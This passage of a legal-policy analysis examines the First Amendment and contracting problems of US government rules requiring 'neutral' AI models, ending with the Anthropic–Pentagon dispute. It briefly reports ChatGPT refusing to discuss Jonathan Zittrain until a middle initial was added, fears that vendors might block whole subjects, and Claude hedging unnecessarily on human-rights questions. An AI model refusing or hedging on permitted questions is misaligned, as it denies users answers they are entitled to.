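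Critics can also draw on *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001). Congress paid for lawyers to represent poor people in disputes over welfare benefits, but barred those lawyers from arguing that a welfare law was invalid. The Court struck down the restriction 5–4. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the program existed to help private people speak, since a lawyer speaks for the client. He also found that the restriction distorted the normal work of lawyers and courts.

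A critic could argue that a general-purpose model also has a normal function, answering the user's question as well as it can, and that removing disfavored concepts distorts that function. The argument has some force when an agency offers a chatbot for the public to use as they like, but very little when a federal employee uses the model to draft a memo, because the employee has no private message for the government to suppress.

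### Threats and retaliation

Officials can also suppress speech by pressuring a company that carries it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about insurers' legal violations if they stopped doing business with the group. The justices held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing views on the government's behalf. They ruled on the NRA's complaint before any trial, so they did not decide whether Vullo had done what the NRA alleged.

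Genevieve Lakier, who teaches First Amendment law at the University of Chicago, thinks the AI order may break this rule. In *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, Roose reported that she described the message to companies as a threat to withhold funding over outputs the administration dislikes. She said it "seems like an unconstitutional act of jawboning", meaning official pressure on private companies over speech. Markey called the effort "patently unconstitutional", but his letters cite only the First Amendment and no ruling on government contracts.

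*Vullo* fits pressure from an official who can investigate an AI company better than it fits an agency's purchasing decision. Lakier explained the case to Platformer for *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025), an article about Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey. According to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), Bailey's office accused four companies of bias because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey could investigate the companies, and his complaint concerned what they told the public. Vullo, the regulator in the earlier case, was in much the same position. An agency that states its terms in a solicitation and then buys from another company has made a more ordinary commercial decision.

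The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) describes a scenario in which purchasing becomes coercion. A chatbot's answer offends the administration and goes viral, and officials threaten the company's contracts unless it makes drastic changes. The center, a legal policy institute at New York University, wrote that this could violate the First Amendment. The claim would be strong because the government would be using its contracts to change an answer that was not part of what it had bought.

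One federal judge has already relied on *Vullo* to block an executive order that used contracts in this way. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to make contractors disclose any business with the law firm Jenner & Block, and to end such contracts where the law allowed. Judge John Bates found that the administration was trying to chill legal representation it disliked, and he blocked the whole order (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). The government appealed. The AI order differs because it names no company and sets terms that any vendor can try to meet, while the Jenner order punished one named firm for its past clients and staff. The ruling would help a vendor mainly if the vendor could show that officials had used the neutrality terms as a pretext.

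### A standard that officials can fill in

Much of the criticism concerns vagueness. Brookings quotes Justice Scalia's warning in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) that vague laws invite arbitrary power. *Johnson* concerned a statute that lengthened prison sentences, and courts demand far more precision from such statutes than from the terms of a purchase. *Finley*, in which the Court tolerated "decency" as a standard for arts grants, is a closer precedent and favors the government.

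The vagueness argument is stronger once a vendor has signed a contract. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three partner groups made it in comments (summarized in EPIC, 2026) on GSA's June 2026 draft. The draft did not define terms such as "objectivity" and allowed testing against the government's own benchmarks. Officials could therefore choose the test, decide that the model had failed it, and end the contract at the contractor's expense.

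Contract law also gives vendors some protection. Judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which here is the government. But bidders are supposed to ask about obvious ambiguities, such as the meaning of "ideologically neutral", before they bid.

Critics worry at least as much about selective enforcement as about honest confusion. The Brennan Center suggested that agency leaders could invoke the ban on ideological judgments to make companies suppress reporting on leaks, security lapses or conflicts of interest. In Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who served in the Biden White House, argued more broadly that ambiguity lets the administration decide which outputs are acceptable. The concern extends beyond the left. R Street's *Trump's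 Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs the free-speech group FIRE, as saying that government interpretation of such principles "is where things always get hairy".

### The rulings on DEI and "gender ideology"

The closest court cases concern other orders that Trump signed in January 2025. One required agencies to make every contractor and grant recipient certify that it runs no DEI programs that violate federal antidiscrimination law. Others required agencies to end "equity-related" grants and to keep federal money from promoting "gender ideology", the administration's term for the view that gender identity can differ from sex.

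Two courts read the certification requirement in opposite ways. In *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump* (2025), a nonprofit that prepares women for construction jobs challenged the requirement, and Judge Matthew Kennelly blocked the Labor Department from enforcing it. He relied on *Alliance for Open Society*. The certification covered all of a recipient's programs, including those that received no federal money, and the government would not explain which DEI programs it considered illegal. The government appealed.

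In *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*, a judge in Maryland also blocked the certification, along with the termination of equity-related grants. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, suspended that injunction in March 2025 and threw it out in February 2026. Chief Judge Albert Diaz wrote that the certification requires recipients only to promise to obey existing law, which they have no right to break. He also held that a president may decide that equity is not a funding priority. The ruling does not prevent a recipient from suing later over a particular decision.

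Judges were more receptive to challenges over "gender ideology". In *San Francisco AIDS Foundation v. Trump* (2025), Judge Jon Tigar barred the government from applying the funding conditions to a group of health and LGBTQ organizations, finding that it was probably using grants to suppress ideas it disliked. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In *Rhode Island Latino Arts v. National Endowment for the Arts* (2025), the Endowment had decided to consider case by case whether a proposed project promoted gender ideology. Judge William Smith ruled that this was viewpoint discrimination against private speech and was not permitted under *Finley*.

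The Rhode Island case is the most useful of these to the critics because it concerns selection. The Endowment was choosing among applicants, as an agency chooses among vendors, and it counted one named set of ideas against them. An AI vendor would still have to overcome a large difference, since Congress set up the Endowment to support artists' own expression, while an agency buys a model to get its own work done. The Fourth Circuit's ruling weighs against the critics, and it binds trial courts in a region where many federal contractors have offices. Under its reasoning, a court might well decline to strike down the phrase "such as DEI" in the abstract and wait for a challenge from a vendor that had lost something because of it.

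### How the argument changes with the wording

Critics can argue that the text of the order singles out one side's ideas and extends to how companies build their models. The first argument is considerably weaker against GSA's October 2026 clause, because its remaining duty concerns accuracy, which is hard to call one party's viewpoint.

The clause's duty to be accurate still applies to how the contractor trains the model. A vendor could object that this affects the product it sells to everyone, but it would have to explain which opinion the duty prevents it from expressing.

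The remaining viewpoint argument concerns enforcement. Under the October clause, the government keeps its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and, as Will reports, may suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. A contracting officer who dislikes a model's politics can therefore stop using it without proving a breach. However, GSA limited what a contractor owes for removing a model after termination for cause to 25 percent of the affected order, which makes the vagueness argument much weaker.

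### Predictions about the models

Some of the critics' objections would apply even if the courts upheld the order. The Brennan Center predicted that companies might block whole subjects, such as climate change, to avoid trouble. To show how crude such filters are, it noted that ChatGPT once refused to discuss the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain but answered when a user added his middle initial. The center also feared that companies might use less visible methods, such as instructing a model to treat Trump's executive orders as authoritative. It conceded that companies might do neither and just advertise their models as neutral, because the order tells the OMB to "afford latitude for vendors" and to account for technical limits.

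EFF argued that the order would discourage developers from correcting racial and gender bias and so make models less accurate. Its most striking figures come from image generators, which the order's binding terms do not cover. More than 90 percent of AI-generated pictures of judges showed men, although women make up about a third of real judges. EFF is right that correcting bias improves accuracy when a model repeats a false stereotype, but such corrections do not always have that effect. Google's Gemini produced pictures of diverse Nazi soldiers because of an attempt to correct this kind of bias.

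Brookings expected the burden to fall hardest on small developers, which cannot absorb the legal risk the way Google or Microsoft can. The OMB's minimum requirements turned out to be less demanding than that forecast implied. A small vendor selling to the Energy Department has more reason to complain, because it must run bias tests and guarantee the results.

Some people who feared the order found its text acceptable. Neil Chilson of the right-leaning Abundance Institute told Oremus that complying would be straightforward. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI called the text "pretty reasonable", provided that officials focus on disclosure and don't start to apply ideological pressure.

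### Who could sue

No known lawsuit has challenged the order itself in the 16 months since Trump signed it. When CDT and its allies objected to GSA's first draft, they cited Anthropic's lawsuit, which arose from a separate dispute with the Pentagon. The order ends with a standard clause saying it creates no enforceable rights. That clause stops a vendor from suing to enforce the order, but it doesn't prevent a constitutional challenge.

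A challenger needs standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the government caused and that a court can remedy. A vendor that lost a contract, or that could show it was ready to bid but could not accept the terms, would have the best claim to standing. A developer that sells through a reseller would have a less direct claim, because the reseller signs the contract and bears the penalty. Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude would have great difficulty showing standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts lost 6–3 because they could not tie their injuries closely enough to the government's pressure. Users who thought a chatbot had become more conservative would likewise have to tie that change to the government.

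A vendor challenging both the principles and the loss of its contract might also have to sue in two courts. Claims for money under a federal contract generally go to the Court of Federal Claims. In August 2025, in a dispute over canceled research grants, the Supreme Court indicated that challenges to the terminations probably belonged there, while an ordinary trial court could hear a challenge to the guidance behind them.

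Lakier told Roose that even if the order violates the First Amendment, it may go unchallenged, and that she was surprised "by how easily these powerful companies have folded". The Brennan Center cites the cost of litigation and the administration's record of retaliation as reasons a company might not sue. Amazon did sue in 2019, claiming that Trump had steered a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract to Microsoft out of hostility to Jeff Bezos. The case ended without a ruling for either side after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and gave Amazon a share.

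The wording of the texts gives companies little to challenge. The order's selective language does not bind vendors directly. The Energy Department's clause does, but it protects every party and ideology alike. The abandoned March draft would have given a challenger much stronger grounds because it named a viewpoint and imposed a duty directly on the contractor.

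## The case that neutrality cannot be written as a contract term

Dropping the reference to DEI made GSA's clause easier to defend in court, but it also left vendors less sure what to deliver. Contractors and procurement lawyers focused on this uncertainty in 2026. A contract has to describe a product well enough for both sides to tell whether the vendor has delivered it, and these critics doubted that the word "neutral" does so. If they are right, the requirement is a bad specification even if the courts uphold the executive order.

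### What contractors told GSA

The June 2026 draft drew the most detailed objections. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to agencies, called "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective terms without testable criteria, and warned that contracting officers might enforce them inconsistently. It asked GSA to write testable criteria or refer to an established evaluation framework, but didn't suggest one. It also objected to GSA's truth-seeking requirement that a model "must be truthful", because every model sometimes gets facts wrong and even a careful contractor could therefore be in breach.

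The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software firms, called the definition of the principles "unworkable as written". It also worried that the government could keep its test methods secret until it used them to end a contract. The association accepted that officials have a reason for secrecy, since a company that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them. It therefore asked for a fixed, general description of the tests at signing. Otherwise, it expected vendors to raise their prices to cover the risk of a failure they could not foresee.

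Larger companies mostly objected to who would bear the duty, an objection that would stand even if everyone agreed on what neutrality is. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were particularly concerned about the draft's effect on open-source and third-party models. Palantir, which runs a platform for other developers' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried about the publishers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The draft could have imposed duties on these publishers even if they never saw any government data.

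GSA met some of them in October. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and Will reports that the final clause extends only to subcontractors that handle government data. The prime contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the prime contractor shows compliance through terms passed down to subcontractors, their signed attestations and records of its own checks. The Coalition had warned that large developers sell on standard terms and don't sign attestations for individual customers, so a small reseller may have to rely mainly on the records of its own checks.

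Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, told Will that the requirement was unworkable "both technically and contractually". The contractual problem is easy to see when a reseller guarantees the politics of a model it cannot retrain. Whether the requirement is technically unworkable depends on what neutrality means.

### Perfect neutrality and approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can avoid favoring some political viewpoints over others. In their view, neutrality itself rests on tolerance and civility, which some people reject, and the midpoint between left and right is also a political position. A model that stays silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Developers also train models on text and ratings from people with political views. And because a model's output is partly random, it could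 be balanced on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer.

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but few contracts need perfection. An agency can hire a cleaning company without defining absolute cleanliness. Fisher and colleagues themselves treat neutrality as a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and describe eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse a political question, give related information instead of answering, set out every reasonable view, or label its own slant. A developer can make the model treat all users alike, make it mirror each user's politics, or publish an account of its leanings. The eighth is a market in which people can choose among models with different slants. They compared the eight on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none did well on all five.

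One of them, uniform neutrality, could go into a contract almost unchanged. It is written as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means that the model M should give about the same answer to a question x whether it has one set of information about the user, K, or another, L. An agency could test this by asking where to register to vote, first as a user in a liberal state and then as a user in a conservative one, and comparing the answers. The test requires no agreement about where the political center lies, but for the same reason it misses a great deal, including any model that gives everyone the same slanted answer.

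The vendor's difficulty, then, is that the order and the contracts call for neutrality without specifying which approximation counts.

### Four meanings of neutrality

Suppose the Energy Department puts a chatbot on its website. A visitor asks whether the government should tax carbon emissions, and then whether human activity is causing climate change. How the chatbot should answer depends on which of four common meanings of neutrality the contract uses.

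| Meaning of neutrality | "Should the government tax carbon emissions?" | "Is human activity causing climate change?" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of opposing requests | Writes equally good memos for and against the tax on request | Writes equally good essays for "yes" and for "no" on request |
| Factual accuracy | Explains the likely effects on prices and emissions | Answers yes |
| Declining to take sides | Gives no verdict | Gives no verdict |
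| Matching public opinion | Divides its answer as the public divides | Divides its answer as the public divides |

A model can satisfy the first three meanings of neutrality at once when it answers questions about the tax. It can write both memos with equal care, get the economics right, and leave the visitor to decide whether lower emissions are worth higher fuel prices. Accurate economics can't settle that last question, because the answer depends on how much a person cares about each.

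A test for one meaning of neutrality can miss a failure of another. A paired-prompt test tells the model which side to argue, so it shows how the model treats people who have already chosen a side. A model could write excellent memos for and against a tax and still recommend the tax to a website visitor who asked an open question. It would pass the kind of test that the OMB gives as its example but break the Energy Department's rule about default answers.

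Matching public opinion is hard to reconcile with the other three. Suppose 55 percent of people favor the tax. The model could give supporters 55 percent of the space in every answer, or it could side with them in 55 conversations out of 100. The second method matches the public exactly, but it gives visitors opposite advice on the same question. Either way, the contract would have to name a poll, since support may change when the question mentions a rebate, and specify whose opinions count, since voters in Texas and California may disagree. The chatbot's advice would also change with the polls, which few agencies would want.

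Declining to take sides is the safest choice for an agency, but it has drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues would say that it favors the stronger side, which on a carbon tax means those who prefer the present law. That is a weak objection to one agency's chatbot, since its refusal to take sides is very unlikely to decide whether Congress passes a tax. Uneven refusals are a more serious problem, because a model that declines to criticize one party's plan but readily criticizes the other's favors the first party, even if each refusal looks cautious.

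The climate change question is harder because accuracy favors one side. Human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and Americans who doubt this are mostly on the right. Equal treatment would require the model to argue a false claim as persuasively as a true one. If the model added a correction only to the essay making the false claim, a strict paired-prompt test would count the difference as bias. Declining to answer would conflict with the order's truth-seeking principle, and matching public opinion would overstate the scientific doubt. The Energy clause, read literally, creates the same problem, because answering that humans are the main cause disadvantages the viewpoint that warming is natural.

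Accurate answers can also favor the right. Coal power causes far more deaths than nuclear power per unit of electricity, and a model that told visitors so would undercut a fear of nuclear power that has long been more common among Democrats than Republicans. A rule that rewarded only symmetry would penalize that answer too.

The obvious fix is to require accuracy on questions of fact and neutrality on questions of opinion. This is probably the most sensible reading of the order, but someone has to decide which questions are which. Fisher and colleagues sketched a decision tree for doing so. They found that "Where can I vote?" is easy to classify with it, but the question about the cause of climate change is not, because people interpret the tree's questions differently.

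Researchers who tested models from 2024 and early 2025 had to decide when a model should take a position, and they openly called such choices subjective. They decided that a model should plainly affirm the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead offered several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers about those rights. The researchers considered this unnecessary hedging, but a contracting officer with another standard could have praised it as neutral.

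### What the developer intended and what the model does

The order combines two tests that require different evidence. Under the first, a model must not "manipulate responses" in favor of dogma. "Manipulate" may hint at a purpose, but an official will mostly have to judge by the model's answers. Under the second, developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, so compliance depends on what people at the company were trying to do. Two models could therefore give identical answers even if only one developer had broken this rule. Evidence of intent is found in training guidelines, instructions to the people who rate answers, and internal messages, which a customer rarely sees.

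*Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper about conflicting goals in responsible AI, draws on the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. By its account, Rawls held that no one could achieve all three, and that neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence what people come to believe. The order's ban on intentional judgments concerns aims. Energy's guarantee about default answers is closer to effects, though a model's answers are much easier to measure than the social influence Rawls had in mind.

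The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT) argued that the intent rule would catch nearly every model. The June draft forbade contractors to introduce ideological judgments intentionally through, among other things, the selection of training data, and every developer selects its data on purpose. ACT's argument is overstated, because a developer that includes a newspaper archive for its good writing does not necessarily intend to introduce the archive's politics. Courts often distinguish what people intend from what they merely cause. The June draft gave no guidance on the harder case of a developer that knows a source leans one way and uses it anyway. ACT's argument is stronger for open-weight models, because a small company that builds on one cannot audit the original developer's decisions and so could not honestly certify what that developer intended.

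The two rules can also conflict. A developer whose model has an unintended lean to the left on taxes has broken only the outputs rule. To comply, it must move the model to the right, which requires a deliberate political judgment about where the middle is. The order's exception for judgments that users can readily see may cover this adjustment if the developer discloses it. GSA left that exception out of its March draft, so a contractor could have faced an objection whether or not it corrected the lean.

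An outputs rule must also allow for chance, so the contract should specify whether one slanted answer in a thousand is a breach. Energy's word "systematically" helps because it refers to a pattern, but it leaves open how strong the pattern has to be.

### A political specification that can be tested

A government can write a precise rule for a model's political content if it is willing to name the content it forbids. China's cybersecurity standards committee did so in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they reach much further than a purchasing contract. They list 31 risks, and the first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state or split the country.

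The document requires a provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks. An assessor draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank must hold at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. To discourage refusals of everything sensitive, a third bank must hold at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those sampled.

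A Chinese provider can therefore run the assessment itself and have a good idea of whether it will pass. Assessors still have to judge individual answers, but they have an official list of what counts as wrong. Compliance is much easier to test because the standard is not meant to be neutral.

An American agency that copied this method would need its own list of unacceptable opinions, and critics of the order say the First Amendment forbids that kind of viewpoint rule. GSA's March draft came closest to such a list by naming DEI. Without the name, the clause was harder to apply, because a tester can at least search for statements about a named subject, while "ideological dogmas" could be almost anything. The phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which appears in both the March draft and the October clause, is also vague. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that she didn't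 know exactly what it meant and feared it could become code for excluding whatever content officials decide to call ideological.

An agency could set a numerical test without condemning any political opinion. It could publish pairs of requests on subjects such as tax, immigration and abortion, and limit how far refusals or the quality of answers may differ between the two sides. The test would measure only equal treatment, though, and the agency would still have to exclude questions with a known factual answer.

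### Promising effort instead of a result

Defenders of a neutrality term can reply that contracts are full of imprecise words. Businesses often promise "reasonable efforts", and a court interpreting the phrase compares what the company did with what a sensible company in its position would have done. The vendor doesn't have to guarantee the result. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement proposed a similar standard, "commercially reasonable efforts", for truthfulness.

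GSA adopted this approach for accuracy in October, but the wording has one flaw. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritize accuracy, "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete. GSA presumably meant that the contractor must also use reasonable efforts to make the model acknowledge uncertainty. Read literally, the clause requires the contractor itself to acknowledge uncertainty, and reasonable efforts would not be enough to comply.

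Contract terms that require effort work well for accuracy because both sides know roughly what they are aiming at. An agency can score a model's answers against facts it already knows, and a contract could set an acceptable error rate, as data entry contracts do. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) doubts that effort terms work even for accuracy, arguing that language models reproduce patterns in their training text and have no mechanism for determining what is factual. This goes too far, because current models can search for documents, compare them and cite them.

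Neutrality has no comparable answer key. Requiring only "reasonable efforts to be neutral" would protect a vendor from a guarantee it cannot keep, but the vendor would still have to guess which of the four meanings the agency intended. Vague effort terms can also be interpreted broadly. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an administration with a political agenda could do this even with the October duty, though he thought the shorter text left less room for it than the drafts had.

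### Disclosure in place of a definition

An agency can require disclosure without defining neutrality. The vendor explains what it did to make the model even-handed and how it tested the result, and the agency decides whether that is good enough for the job. The title of the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* suggests that the firm saw the OMB memorandum largely this way.

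Vought relied mainly on disclosure. He set no passing score and added nothing to the order's definition of neutrality. A vendor either hands over the documents on his minimum list or doesn't, so a breach of that duty is easy to establish. His memorandum also lets agencies use the disclosures to compare competing offers, if the solicitation lists this among the criteria. Officials who compare offers routinely judge quality, such as which bidder has the better technical plan. They could prefer the model with the more convincing evidence of balance without having to set a threshold between neutral and biased.

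But he did not make disclosure sufficient. Agencies must obtain enough information "to determine whether that LLM complies" with both principles, so an official still has to judge neutrality without a working definition. The order's threat of termination also remains. A vendor that refuses to supply a model card has plainly failed to comply, but it is much less clear whether a vendor has complied if it supplies every document and then disputes an official's view of its model's answers.

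Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy has lobbied for federal rules on buying AI, thinks the disclosures are too weak. The OMB set no minimum level of detail for a model card. In its card for Grok 4, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce that bias, and the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Nothing on the OMB's minimum list would clearly rule out either card. Hickok also objects to vendors testing their own models. An earlier OMB memorandum required independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, but the 2025 guidance on the Unbiased AI Principles doesn't mention it.

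Her complaint that reports of bad answers go only to the vendor is less persuasive, because Vought also told agencies to create a process for their own staff to report violations. The complaint holds up better for members of the public who use an agency's chatbot, since the memorandum doesn't require agencies to collect reports from them.

Ordinary contract language could close most of these gaps. An agency could list the topics that matter for its work, have an outside evaluator run paired requests on each, and require the vendor to supply the method and results. Both sides could tell whether the vendor had complied, even if they disagreed about politics. Energy's clause already requires bias tests and a yearly recheck, but it also makes the contractor guarantee that default answers favor no viewpoint. A vendor could run every test on schedule, disclose every result, and still face a claim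 of breach because its model answered the question about climate change with a plain yes.

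## Whose speech a model's answer is, and what the Anthropic rulings decided

A vendor accused of breach because its model answered a question about climate change with a plain yes might reply that the government is policing its speech. That reply works only if the answer was the vendor's speech, but it could also have been the speech of the agency whose website displayed it or the visitor who asked for it. In 2026 two federal courts ruled on Anthropic's free-speech claim against the government, which arose from its dispute with the Pentagon, and reached opposite results. Neither court based its ruling on whether a model's answers, or the choices that shape them, count as speech.

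### Three speakers in three settings

The same model can run in a federal employee's drafting tool, on an agency's website and in an app that anyone can download. These uses differ in who asks for the text, who checks it and who puts a name to it.

The drafting tool's user is a federal employee at work, and the Supreme Court gives such employees little room to claim the words as their own. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a Los Angeles prosecutor said his superiors had punished him for a memo that criticized a search warrant. The Court held, 5–4, that public employees who write as part of their jobs are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment does not stop their employer from disciplining them for that writing. The developer's claim is also weak, because nobody reading the finished letter takes it for the developer's opinion, so the agency has the strongest claim.

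An agency has the best claim to be the speaker when its public chatbot answers questions about the agency's own business, provided it controls the content closely enough to satisfy *Shurtleff*. Its claim is weaker when visitors ask for opinion pieces on other subjects, because the developer's training then largely determines how the model argues for the visitor's view.

Any speech in the answers from the developer's own consumer app belongs to the developer and the user, not the government. A user who asks for a eulogy, edits it and reads it at a funeral is the speaker, much as a politician is the speaker of a ghostwritten address. A user who asks an open question and only reads the reply is closer to a listener, and listeners have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people request foreign "communist political propaganda" in writing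 before the post office would deliver it. The justices relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. The government therefore could not freely censor a chatbot's answers to the public even if those answers were nobody's speech.

| Setting | Developer | Agency | User | Law that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff drafting tool | Weak claim, since staff choose what to keep | Best claim, once an official adopts the text | Weak claim, since employees write for their employer | Government speech, and the freedom to choose tools |
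| Agency chatbot for the public | Stronger the further the subject is from agency business | Best claim for answers about agency business | Best claim for opinion pieces the visitor requests | Government speech, unless the agency opens the chatbot to any subject |
| Developer's consumer product | Best claim for answers that its chosen values shape | No claim | Best claim for text the user requests and adopts | Ordinary First Amendment protection for speakers and listeners |

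When the agency is the speaker, the vendor has no speech of its own to defend. But a rule that changes what a developer itself tells the public must pass a demanding constitutional test. Neutrality terms apply directly only to the government's uses, where the agency usually has the best claim to be the speaker. The developer's rights matter mainly if it has to change its consumer product to comply, the problem critics raise under *Alliance for Open Society*.

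### Design choices as expression

Two recent Supreme Court decisions give developers their best argument. The first, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts. Texas had barred platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, a kind of neutrality rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it decides, under its own standards, which posts to display, demote or label. She also rejected Texas's aim of correcting the balance of opinion on private platforms. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Alito dismissed the discussion of expression as nonbinding, but lower courts will probably follow it.

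The other decision is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a Colorado web designer, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples. The Court ruled 6–3 that Colorado could not compel her to make them for those couples. Each site would have been made to order and told the couple's story, but the majority held that it would still be Smith's speech.

Developers can combine the two. They choose training data, write down how the model should behave, and reward answers that fit. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describing it as "a set of normative principles", which include respect for privacy and political freedom. If a platform expresses itself by ranking other people's posts, a company that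 trains a model to discuss abortion or taxes a particular way seems to express itself at least as much. Under *303 Creative*, it shouldn't matter that each answer responds to a customer's request.

Trump's order somewhat supports this argument, because its ban on encoding ideological judgments rests on the assumption that a company can convey an ideology through its model. A government lawyer defending the ban would have trouble arguing in court that the model's outputs express nothing on the company's behalf.

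But both precedents involved people who were closer to the words than a developer is to a model's answers. Smith intended to design each site herself, and Colorado had agreed before the ruling that her designs would be expressive. No employee of a developer reads an answer before the user does. Kagan also declined to rule on feeds that respond only to users' behavior, without any content standards of the platform's own. A model that mostly tells users what they seem to want to hear would be closer to those feeds than to the moderated ones she described.

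### Answers that nobody chose

The opposing argument starts from the premise that no person meant what the model wrote. The developer may never have thought about the question and might disagree with the reply. If a model writes equally good memos for and against a carbon tax, the memos don't show what its developer thinks of the tax.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this possibility in a separate opinion in *Moody*. She imagined platform owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine which posts qualify. She questioned whether a human being with First Amendment rights would have made the expressive choice. A developer that asks its model to be "fair" and leaves the details to training is in much the same position.

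A federal judge in Florida considered the argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to them for months, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared its product to video games and other protected media, but she thought it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

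*Garcia* gives the government limited support. Conway ruled before any evidence was in, and she left open whether the chatbot's words were speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. The case also concerned harm to a child, which a state may have strong reasons to prevent whether or not the chatbot's words are speech.

The argument that a model's answer has no author is strong for a single answer but weaker for a pattern of answers, and political neutrality is mostly a matter of patterns. No one at a company decides what its model will tell a particular visitor about a local zoning dispute. But if a company trains its model never to volunteer an opinion on abortion, that decision applies to every conversation on the subject, even though no employee wrote the replies.

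The order's ban on intentional judgments applies to the features of a model that are most plausibly the developer's speech. The Energy Department's clause also covers leans that a model picked up by accident from its training text, and it's hard to say whose speech those are. Energy's broader rule is therefore harder for a vendor to satisfy, but it may be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge when applied to accidental leans. A vendor could still object that correcting such a lean requires it to make a political choice it would rather not make.

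### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's lawsuits were about limits on the military use of Claude, not political neutrality, and the government did not rely on the Unbiased AI Principles when it acted against the company. The lawsuits matter for neutrality terms because they produced the fullest rulings so far on what the government may do to an AI vendor that rejects a contract term and criticizes it in public.

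According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

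In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides also argued their case in the press.

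On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

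The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. His language resembled that of the neutrality order, but his complaint was that the company had tried to dictate how the military fights. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. GSA removed Anthropic's models from the platform it runs for other agencies, and the Treasury, State and other departments cut ties within days.

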